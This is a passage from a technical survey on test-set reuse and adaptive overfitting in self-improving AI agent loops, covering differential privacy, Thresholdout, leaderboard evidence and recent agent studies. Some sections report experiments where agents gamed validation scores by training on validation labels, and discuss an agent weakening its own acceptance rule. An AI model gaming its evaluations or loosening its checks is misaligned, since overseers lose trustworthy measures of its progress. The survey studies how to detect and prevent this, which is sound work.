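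Setting items aside for development makes the test less sensitive. If half of a benchmark's 500 tasks become development tasks, the smallest gain that an ordinary 5% test detects 80% of the time rises from 3.5 to 5.0 points, assuming the two versions being compared get different results on 10% of tasks. Using retired test sets for development avoids this loss of sensitivity. A proposer may also need less detail from the test set than expected. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, research agents that received only one bit per test did about as well as agents that saw scores.

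The guarantee fails if information about the test items reaches the proposer in any other way. It could leak through an error message from a test run, a shared log file, or an operator who watches the hidden scores and rewrites the proposer's instructions. Several agents that use one test set and exchange results also form a single search, so the count must include all their decisions. For a similar problem in competitions, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a sufficient test-set size for the Ladder that grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

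## Adding noise to test results: the reusable holdout and differential privacy

Accept-or-reject feedback protects a test set by limiting the number of possible transcripts. Another approach is to return a score with random noise added. The right amount of noise hides the effect of any single test item and still leaves the score roughly correct. The method comes from research on privacy, where the aim is to publish averages without revealing any one person's data.

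### Differential privacy

A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item, and for any set of outputs $O$,

$$P(M(S)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(S')\in O)+\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, replacing one item hardly changes the probability of any output. The term $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions and can be zero.

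For example, replacing one item in a test set of 1,000 changes a score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the loop adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 point, whose density falls by a factor of $e$ for each point of distance from its centre. Moving the centre by 0.1 points changes the density by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, so the procedure has $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$. A reported score between 71% and 72% is then at most 10.5% more likely with one version of the test set than with the other. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about the same as the sampling error in the score of a system with 70% accuracy.

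An exact score is not differentially private, because replacing one test item can change the result from 70.0% with certainty to 69.9% with certainty. An exact accept-or-reject decision is not private either, because replacing one item can change it. Therefore, although privacy and a small number of transcripts both give protection, neither implies the other.

Older theories of overfitting also used the idea that a stable algorithm, one whose output changes little when one input changes, cannot overfit. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains why adaptive searches need stability of the whole output distribution. Differential privacy provides it, along with two useful properties:

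- Processing a private output cannot make it less private, as long as the processing does not use the data again. If a proposer sees only noisy scores, the candidate it writes is itself a private output of the test set, however the proposer works.
- Privacy losses add up in a predictable way. A hundred answers with $\varepsilon=0.01$ each have a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. A sharper theorem gives about 0.54 if $\delta$ is one in a million, because the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

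### Why a private search cannot overfit much

Suppose a search picks a candidate by an $\varepsilon$-private procedure, and consider one test item. If a random replacement had taken that item's place during the search, the item would be new to the resulting candidate. The candidate would then get it right with a probability equal to the average true score. Privacy means that using the original item instead can raise this probability by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The same holds for every item, so

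$$\text{average measured score}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{average true score}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and an average true score of 70%, the measured score averages at most 71.4%. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) attributes this observation to Frank McSherry.

A small average error still allows a large error in an occasional run. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved the first bound that holds with high probability. One of their proofs uses Bayes' rule, by which learning the chosen candidate changes the probability of a test set by the same factor as learning the test set changes the probability of choosing that candidate. Under differential privacy, replacing one test item changes this factor only slightly, so it stays close to 1 for most test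 sets. The choice of candidate then reveals little about which items are in the test set, and test sets on which the candidate scores misleadingly well remain rare.

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, obtained a stronger bound with a thought experiment. Suppose a private search overfits badly in one run out of 100. An imaginary monitor, given all the true scores, is applied to about 100 runs on separate test sets and picks the candidate with the largest error. The monitor only processes private outputs, so its choice is also private and cannot overfit much on average. But 100 runs would often include a badly overfitted candidate, which the monitor would pick. This contradiction means that bad runs must be rarer than one in 100.

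Jung and colleagues give a simpler proof. After the run has ended and all scores have been reported, they imagine drawing a new test set at random from those that could have produced the same transcript, weighting each by its probability given the transcript. The new set and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the original set and the transcript, so the reported scores, which are usually close to the scores on the original set, must usually be close to the scores on the new set too. Because the reported scores were fixed before the draw, they must also be close to the average score over all possible draws. Differential privacy keeps that average close to the true score, because the transcript reveals little about any single test item.

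The total error is therefore roughly the error from the added noise plus $e^\varepsilon-1$, with small terms for rare failures. More noise increases the noise error but reduces $e^\varepsilon-1$.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues used these results to design Thresholdout, a procedure for reusing a holdout set. The analyst has full access to a training set but can use the holdout set only through Thresholdout. The operator chooses a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. Thresholdout then works as follows:

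1. It adds Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to the threshold.
2. The analyst submits a model or other quantity to check. If the budget is used up, Thresholdout gives no answer.
3. Otherwise, it calculates the score on both sets and compares the difference with the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$.
4. If the difference is no larger than that, it returns the training score, and the budget stays the same.
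5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise of scale $\sigma$, takes one unit from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a model scores 80% in training and 78% on the holdout set, the reusable holdout will usually return 80%. If the model scores 80% in training but 65% on the holdout set, it will return a value close to 65%.

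When the two scores agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, because the returned number comes from the training set. The noise in the comparison hides the influence of any single holdout item. This procedure uses the sparse vector technique, in which only the comparisons that exceed the threshold add substantially to the privacy loss. For $n$ holdout items, the total $\varepsilon$ is at most $2B/(\sigma n)$, however many questions the analyst asks.

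### The experiment without a signal

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data whose attributes had no true correlation with the labels. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst kept an attribute if its correlations with the label in the two sets had the same sign and were both at least one standard deviation from zero. The final classifier was a vote among up to 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations.

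With ordinary reuse of the holdout set, this classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. A normal approximation reproduces the figure. About 32% of useless attributes pass the training condition, and 16% of those pass the holdout condition with the same sign, which leaves about 500 attributes. Their average correlation with the holdout labels is 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. The 500 correlations add up to an average margin of 7.6 in favor of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so the vote gets about 63% of the labels right.

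With Thresholdout, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout set. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 4 points, because the threshold was 0.04 and Thresholdout returns the training score whenever the training and holdout scores are that close. For a useless attribute, the difference between the training and holdout correlations has a standard deviation of only 0.014. Without the added noise, more than 99% of such attributes would fall within the threshold, so the analyst would almost always see the training correlation. The holdout set therefore had little influence on which attributes the analyst selected, and it could still show that the final classifier was poor.

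In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments used Gaussian noise of 0.01, less than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover them.

### How much data adaptive questions need

Suppose a search requires $k$ scores, and each reported score should be within $\alpha$ of the true score. The number of test items needed grows with $1/\alpha^2$ in every case below, but its growth with $k$ depends on how the loop reports the scores.

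| Questions and answers | Growth with $k$ | From 100 to 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---:|
| All questions chosen in advance, exact scores | $\log k$ | 2 times as many items |
| Adaptive questions, noisy scores | $\sqrt k$ | 10 times |
| Adaptive questions, exact scores | $k$ | 100 times |
| Adaptive questions, new items for each | $k$ | 100 times |

The figures leave out smaller logarithmic factors. The square root appears because the total privacy loss over $k$ answers grows as $\sqrt k$. Noise of size $\alpha$ gives each answer an $\varepsilon$ of about $1/(n\alpha)$, so $k$ answers have a total $\varepsilon$ of about $\sqrt k/(n\alpha)$. Keeping this total below $\alpha$ requires $n$ to be at least about $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$, which is Bassily and colleagues' bound.

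Loops that test many candidates per round can, in theory, need less data. The first paper by Dwork and colleagues describes a method for answering $k$ questions whose data requirement grows with $r\log k$, where $r$ is the number of rounds in which the questions depend on earlier answers. For a loop that tests 50 candidates in each of ten rounds, $k$ is 500 but $r$ is only 10. Another of their methods has a data requirement that grows only with a power of $\log k$, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible test items, which is $2^{100}$ for items with 100 yes-or-no attributes.

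Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. According to Bassily and colleagues, these results show that accurate answers to $k$ adaptive questions require at least about

$$\min\{\sqrt k,\sqrt{\log|\mathcal X|}\}/\alpha$$

items, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible items. This bound holds even with unlimited computing power. A related result limits fast methods. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a method that answers more than about $n^2$ adaptive questions must take time exponential in $\log|\mathcal X|$.

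The proofs assume a hostile analyst who knows the true distribution of the items. They use fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers developed to trace leaked copies of a file. Any accurate answers to the analyst's questions reveal which items are in the data set, and the analyst can then ask about a property that only those items share. A self-improvement loop is unlikely to reach the computational limit, since $n^2$ is a million questions for 1,000 items. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) gives improved lower bounds and lists the same order of $\sqrt k$ for methods with limited computing power and very many possible items.

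### Benchmarks with several scores

The lower bounds apply to methods that answer every question accurately. The Ladder avoids them because it only has to track the best score so far. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this advantage can disappear when a benchmark has several criteria and users can choose how to weight them.

With one score, only a new record gives the search new information, but with several scores, a candidate that sets no overall record can still be the best under some weighting, such as one that puts most weight on speed. For any fixed number of criteria, the amount of data needed to track the best scores grows with $\log k$. However, the part of that amount due to adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and at about $\log k$ criteria the total reaches the order of $\sqrt k$. The $\sqrt k$ lower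 bound holds even if the benchmark reports only an approximate winner for each weighting.

Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a random rule for sending each question to one of two models, and the final submission was a majority vote of the rules that had looked good. In one version, the attacker saw a score only when it set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw all the task scores of any submission that no earlier one matched or beat on every task. The table compares the two versions over 250 trials. The gap is the 90th percentile, in points, of the largest error in the published best score. A false winner is a submission that ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones.

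| Benchmark | Gap, overall records | Gap, task scores | False winners, overall records | False winners, task scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

The final submission never ranked first on the held-out items. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, and they were built to overfit, so they don't show how often normal development causes the same problem. They do suggest caution about showing a loop's proposer separate test scores for each task category.

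Allouah and Duchi's method, Frontier Ladder, releases a submission's scores only if the submission improves on earlier ones by a clear margin under some weighting of the scores. It adds noise to the comparison and to the released scores. With this noise, the amount of data needed grows with the square root of the number of releases, whereas it grows in direct proportion under a bound based on counting transcripts.

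### What the constants do to small test sets

Growth rates leave out constant factors, which are large for differential privacy. The next table gives the number of items needed for a 95% probability that the estimated scores of all 100 candidates are within 5 points of their true scores. The figures use Hoeffding's inequality unless noted.

| What the search receives | Items needed |
|---|---:|
| Nothing until all 100 candidates exist | 1,700 |
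| Accept-or-reject decisions, at most 10 acceptances | 7,800 |
| Scores rounded to whole points | 115,000 |
| Exact scores, with new items for each candidate | 166,000 |
| Scores with Gaussian noise, by Jung and colleagues' bound | 320,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 10, by the original proof | 55 million |

The figures for rounded scores come from counting possible transcripts, with 101 possible answers per question. Adding noise requires fewer items than using fresh samples once there are more than about 300 tests. It requires fewer than rounding after about 1,000 tests, the point at which noise and rounding each require about 1.1 million items.

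The guarantees are too loose to be useful on test sets of a few hundred items. For 20 noisy scores on 500 items, Jung and colleagues' formula allows an error of more than 80 points. The actual error would usually be far smaller, because the formula covers even the most adversarial search, but the proof doesn't establish how much smaller.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) tightened the earlier bounds in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, but still found that noisy answers beat splitting the data only when both the data set and the number of questions were large. For 5,000 items and up to 50,000 questions, their bound on the error of the Gaussian method was within a factor of 2.5 of the error caused by a deliberate attack, so better proofs could lower the bound only a little for that kind of attack.

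Their alternative, Guess and Check, is designed to benefit from searches that are less adversarial. It splits the data into a guess set and a holdout set. Any method may use the guess set to propose a score and a margin of error, for example 72% plus or minus 5 points. If the holdout set confirms the proposal, Guess and Check releases it unchanged. If not, it releases a rounded holdout score and makes later checks stricter.

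In the experiments, this procedure beat data splitting once the dataset had about 2,000 items, and it answered roughly a hundred times as many questions as the best bound for Gaussian noise alone allowed. In one run with 30,000 items, only four of 40,000 checks failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the actual largest error. But at most 200 in 40,000 questions, those whose position was a perfect square, were designed to overfit. A self-improvement loop in which every candidate builds on earlier results could fail more checks.

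Guess and Check gets its guarantee from counting the possible sequences of passes, failures and rounded scores, much as REUSE counts acceptances, and it adds no noise to the holdout scores. Noise can still improve the guesses. With 8,000 items, guesses made using Thresholdout allowed nearly a hundred times as many valid answers as guesses made using Gaussian noise.

### An acceptance rule with noise

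A self-improvement loop can use Thresholdout with development data in place of the training set. The loop then selects promising candidates by their development results and uses the test set only to reject those whose gains do not hold up. Dwork and colleagues note that the comparison can be one-sided, so that Thresholdout responds only when the development result is too high.

Suppose the loop has 20,000 development items and 10,000 test items, and candidates disagree with the incumbent on 10% of them. It considers only candidates with a development gain of at least 2 points. It vetoes a candidate if the development gain exceeds the test gain by more than 1.5 points, and it has a budget of ten vetoes. With $\sigma=0.1$ points, the noise has a scale of 0.2 points in the threshold, 0.4 in the comparison and 0.1 in any test gain it reports.

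| Candidate | Development gain | Test gain | Likely result | Vetoes left |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| A | 2.4 | 2.0 | Accept, report 2.4 | 10 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.1 | Veto, report about 0.1 | 9 |
| C | 0.8 | not used | Reject on development data | 9 |

The rule vetoes about 2.4% of candidates that have not overfitted the development data, so 100 such candidates would use up two or three vetoes. It vetoes about 94% of candidates that have a development gain of 2.6 points but no true gain. Without noise, these figures would be about 0.005% and 99.97%. Noise therefore makes each decision on a new candidate less reliable, so it is worth adding only if it prevents enough overfitting later.

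The formal guarantee in this example is too weak to be useful. Changing one test item can change a gain by $2/n$, twice as much as it can change a score, so the total $\varepsilon$ is $4B/(\sigma n)=4$. At that $\varepsilon$, changing one item could change the probability of a transcript by a factor of 55. Guaranteeing an error of about 1 point requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.01, which would take 4 million test items with the same noise.

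The loop could instead leave out the noise and return only whether it vetoed each candidate. With the same 10,000 items, 100 tests and at most ten vetoes, transcript counting guarantees that the error in every measured test gain is at most about 3 points. That bound is too loose to certify a gain of 1 or 2 points.

Like run-to-run noise, added noise slows both real and false progress. If true effects and test-set luck are both normally distributed, it slows both kinds of progress in the same proportion, so it doesn't improve the mix of real and false gains from a single decision.

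Decision-only feedback is better for most agent loops because it needs far fewer items. A veto rule suits a loop with plentiful development data and many real improvements, because agreement between the two sets adds little to the data needed and only vetoes use up the budget. Adding noise to this rule helps when the test set is very large and there are many vetoes, since the data needed then grow with the square root of the number of vetoes instead of in proportion to it. Noise can also be worthwhile when the search needs a thousand or more scores and the operator has about a million items.

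### Use in self-improving agents

Recent acceptance rules for agents mostly use methods other than adding noise. Sun and colleagues list error budgets, sequential tests and sealed audits as the statistical controls in recent work on self-modification, and none of these relies on noisy scores. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, cites the reusable holdout but requires fresh items for every candidate, as well as a separate sample for each candidate to check the automatic scorer against a more trusted one. Lonkar tested this proposal only in a statistical simulation, not on a working agent.

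The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) restricts feedback without adding noise. Its subagents never see the held-out cases, and the program that coordinates them extracts only the overall pass rate after each round, to check for overfitting. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The paper presents this as its one defensible evidence of generalisation, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases. Even if two cases improved and none got worse, a sign test would give a p-value of 25%. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points, and noise large enough to hide that change would also hide most real improvements.

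## Why long-used benchmarks have often stayed informative

Researchers have tested models on the same public benchmarks for years, usually with exact scores and no correction for repeated use. Those who rechecked heavily used benchmarks mostly found that higher scores came from better models. In theory, though, repeated testing with exact scores can ruin a test set quickly. One speech recognition contest scored 24,263 submissions on 3,171 public test items. By the majority-vote formula, an attacker with that many scores could get about 99% of 3,171 yes-or-no labels right without knowing anything about the task.

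### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that had been in heavy use for almost ten years, ImageNet and the smaller, ten-class CIFAR-10. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process, which gave them 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

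Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and about 10 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and the newer models kept their lead. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the newer models' lead had come from luck on the old images, each extra point on the old tests would have corresponded to less than one on the new tests.

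The new images were probably harder. Recht and colleagues asked paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, then drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool according to how often workers had picked each image. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test for the set that best matched the original images, 3.2 points lower for a set that required images to be picked more often, and 2.1 points higher for the images picked most often.

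Harder images can also explain why a one-point gain on the original test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one, since scores near 100% have little room to differ. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which image difficulty follows a normal distribution and each classifier has a fixed skill. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ should fall by the same amount, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The last column of the table applies this to some of their results.

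| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Fall in $\Phi^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.34 |
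| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10 the fall is about the same for the weakest and the best model, so there is no sign that overfitting grew with accuracy. On ImageNet the fall is slightly larger for the best model. With a fall of 0.32, that model would have scored 73.6% instead of 72.2%, so overfitting could account for about a point, though a wider spread of difficulty would have the same effect. Recht and colleagues also note that if test-set reuse had inflated every model's original score by the same number of points, their comparison could not have detected it.

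A large drop in a self-improved agent's score on newly written tasks is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. Evaluators should also run the original version on those tasks, to compare the agent's improvement there with its improvement on the fixed test set.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder new items because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

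Accuracy was the measure in 34 of the competitions. In most of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was under 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, one took its roughly 4,000 test items from only seven people, and three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items. In the speech contest with 24,263 submissions, the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

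The competitions showed some signs of mild overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public part of the test set than on the private part. Across the largest competitions, more of the differences between public and private scores were statistically significant than chance would predict, especially among top submissions. However, the significance test assumes that each submission has its own random split. Submissions to one contest share a split, so chance affects similar submissions in similar ways.

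A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores generally rise together. At least one team in a contest on Higgs boson data was an exception. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public ranking, but finished eighth. Of these cases, this is the most similar to an automated accept-or-reject loop.

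The Kaggle results are least reassuring for small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues set aside the competitions with very few test items as outliers. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, while most agent loops test on 40 to 500.

### Possible explanations

When models make the same mistakes, chance raises or lowers their test scores by similar amounts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. A standard calculation that ignores this similarity guarantees with 95% probability that 257,000 models fixed in advance will all score within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy on 50,000 images. Accounting for the similarity raises the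 number of models about fourfold.

That benefit is smaller than it sounds, because the largest error grows so slowly with the number of models that a fourfold increase in models is equivalent to narrowing the margin by only about 5%. Mania and colleagues get a much larger number, about 100 million models, by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent. They note that real models don't quite fit this assumption, but expect the true limit to be higher still.

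A loop can overfit the test set even when each version is very similar to the last. In the earlier example of small edits, each candidate agreed with the incumbent on 98% of the items, but a large false gain built up because the edits kept affecting different items. An operator can measure this spread by counting the items whose outcome changed at least once during the run.

The number of possible answers matters too. Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting takes more queries when items have more classes, which fits ImageNet's 1,000 classes better than CIFAR-10's ten. The protection also has a limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound on the false gain from $k$ tests on $n$ items with $m$ classes is

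$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\ \frac kn\right\}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the number of classes, and it is larger once $k$ exceeds $n/m$, which is only 50 tests for ImageNet. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) showed that deliberate attacks can reach this bound, up to logarithmic factors. Having many classes therefore makes accidental overfitting less likely but doesn't prevent deliberate overfitting.

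Worst-case bounds on overfitting allow for an analyst who deliberately attacks the test set, which ordinary researchers don't do. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, prove better bounds for analysts who can make only limited use of old results, or who give most weight to their first ones. The bounds range from the non-adaptive case to the fully adversarial one, depending on how strong these tendencies are. Nobody has measured these tendencies in language-model agents. An accept-or-reject loop may not limit the influence of old results in the way the bounds require, because an accepted edit stays in the system even after the proposer has lost all record of why it was accepted.

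The remaining explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. They measure how much information the referee would need to reproduce a model. If a short description is enough, the model can't contain much information about particular test items, and counting the possible descriptions gives a limit on how much it can overfit. The referee must have been asleep because anyone who followed the field already knows which methods did well on that test set.

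### Rebuilding an agent's work from a short description

Bertran and colleagues tested this last explanation in June 2026 with research agents, whose memory can be wiped. An explorer agent repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received its score on a validation set. A compressor agent summarised the explorer's strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from that summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code. All the agents ran on Claude Opus. The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences, classifying CIFAR-10 images, classifying ImageNet images, generating images, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and language modelling.

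The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their held-out scores in all eight tasks, even over several hundred rounds. The team passed the strategies behind the 41 new best scores to the reproducer, which matched the explorer's score or came within 5% of it in 38 cases at both prompt lengths. The three failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual settings still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at 8, when the summary no longer had room for settings such as the batch size.

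The 5% criterion is loose for some tasks. Reproducers given an empty summary reached 91.1% on sentiment and 79.2% on census income, compared with 94.3% and 81.9% for the best models in the experiment with one-bit feedback. An empty summary would therefore probably have counted as a match on both tasks, which supplied eight of the 38 matches. The gene-expression task is more informative, since an empty summary gave 61.8% and the best one-bit model reached 74.9%.

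In that separate experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. In all eight tasks, over three runs each, it did at least as well on held-out data as an explorer that saw scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were choosing among quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. On the five classification tasks, the validation and held-out scores of the selected models differed by at most 1.9 points.

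To check that compression fails when a model has overfitted, they also ran a stress test. They told explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and gave them the validation data, including the labels. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries fell more than 5% short of the explorer in all 38 of those cases, and in 6 of the other 64.

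The stress test shows that a short summary can't contain memorised answers. It is weaker evidence about the slow overfitting of an accept-or-reject loop, where the proposer never sees the items and the false gain may be only 2 or 3 points. With these thresholds, a false gain of 3 points at 70% accuracy would not count as overfitting or trigger the alarm.

The main experiment also has a gap. For six of the tasks, the validation and held-out data were random halves of the same evaluation pool, and most of these pools came from public benchmarks. If years of published research have adapted standard methods to such a benchmark, or if Claude memorised parts of it, both halves benefit equally, so comparing them can't detect the effect. Unlike Arora and Zhang's referee, the reproducer could draw on research from those years.

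The formal guarantee for short summaries is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 items and 6 points on 50,000. Bertran and colleagues explain that the bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real summaries come from a much smaller set of familiar choices.

### Cases where reuse did mislead

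Automatic tuning of a model's settings is closer to a self-improvement loop than most published research is. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs. Many runs replaced one configuration with another that scored better in validation but did worse on new data, though the loss was usually small. In about 10% of runs, however, the final configuration did worse on new data than the default settings or the first configuration tried.

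Investment strategies give a more extreme example. Developers test them on past prices, often many times, before using them on new ones. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared past and later performance for 888 strategies with at least six months of later data. A strategy's past Sharpe ratio, which is its average excess return divided by volatility, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. Some of this is noise, since an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, and markets also change. But the more often a developer had tested a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of its past performance, which is what overfitting would produce.

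Reusing test data may have done much more damage in trading than on ImageNet because the real differences between trading strategies are small compared with the noise. The same becomes true of a self-improvement loop late in a run, when the large improvements have already been found.

### When the agent can keep enlarging itself

The reassuring studies cover models that people built in familiar ways from separate training data, but a self-modifying agent may be able to add memories, tools and code without limit. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when such an agent can still learn reliably from a finite sample.

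One measure of a model class's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers on a line that use the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$. An agent that raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score makes a sensible change each time, but without a cap on the degree, the VC dimension of its model class can grow without limit. A guarantee that holds for every possible source of data exists if and only if the class of all models the agent could reach under its own rules has a finite VC dimension.

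Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose an acceptance rule with two conditions, called Two-Gate:

- The candidate's validation error is lower than the incumbent's by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$.
- The candidate's model class lies inside a family that the operator fixed before looking at the validation data, with a VC dimension of at most $K$.

Here $\varepsilon$ is large enough that, with high probability, every model in the fixed family has a validation error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. The measured improvement can then exceed the true improvement by at most $2\varepsilon$, so each accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The loop can reuse the validation set because the bound covers the whole family at once. An appendix requires fresh or specially protected data if validation results influence the proposals, but the proof covers such proposals without this as long as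 they stay inside the family.

With $n$ validation items, $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{K/n}$. If the constant is 1, the VC dimension $K$ is 50 and $n$ is 5,000, then $\varepsilon$ is about 10 points, and a candidate would need a measured gain of more than 20 points.

It is easy to impose a finite limit on an agent's VC dimension, but hard to make that limit small enough to be useful. An agent that can only change a 1,000-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and no randomness in its answers, has a VC dimension of at most about 17,000. That satisfies the theorem, but is far too large for Two-Gate to certify anything on a few hundred tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin leave open how to calculate a tighter limit for an agent that changes several of its parts at once. They also require that the agent can't weaken the rule itself, since a looser rule would let it accept more changes that look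 like improvements.

### When the reassuring record should carry over

The benchmark studies are most relevant to large gains on large test sets. ImageNet accuracy rose by 26 points between AlexNet and the best model that Recht and colleagues tested, while the sampling error of a single score was about 0.2 points. A point or two of overfitting would explain little of that rise. It could explain all of the measured gain from a 1-point edit, and on 500 tasks the sampling error is larger than the edit's effect. A loop that finds a 15-point improvement early on, using 10,000 randomly drawn items, is in much the same position as ImageNet researchers were. The comparison no longer holds by round 200, when the same loop is deciding between edits worth half a point.

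The candidates also have to come from information other than the test items. Image researchers trained their models on separate data and used the test set to choose among them. An agent that reads its failed test tasks and adds notes to its memory is closer to the explorers in the stress test, even if nobody told it to cheat. Hiding the items from the proposer removes the easiest way to overfit, and limiting how much text or code each change may add leaves less room for leaked answers.

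Operators can test for the rest by adapting Bertran and colleagues' method. They give a fresh copy of the original agent a short description of the accepted changes, without the test tasks or the exact wording of the edits, and have it rebuild the changes. If the rebuilt agent keeps most of the measured gain, the gain probably doesn't depend on details that happened to suit the test set. If the gain disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because a real improvement may also depend on details the description left out.

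## What the records of self-improving agents show

The score in an agent's log can rise because of lucky evaluations, changes that help only on the tasks used in the search, extra computation, or a change in how the score is calculated. Studies published in 2026 found evidence of all four, and several also found gains that carried over to new tasks. Most of these studies kept the language model fixed and changed only the harness around it.

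### How current systems decide what to keep

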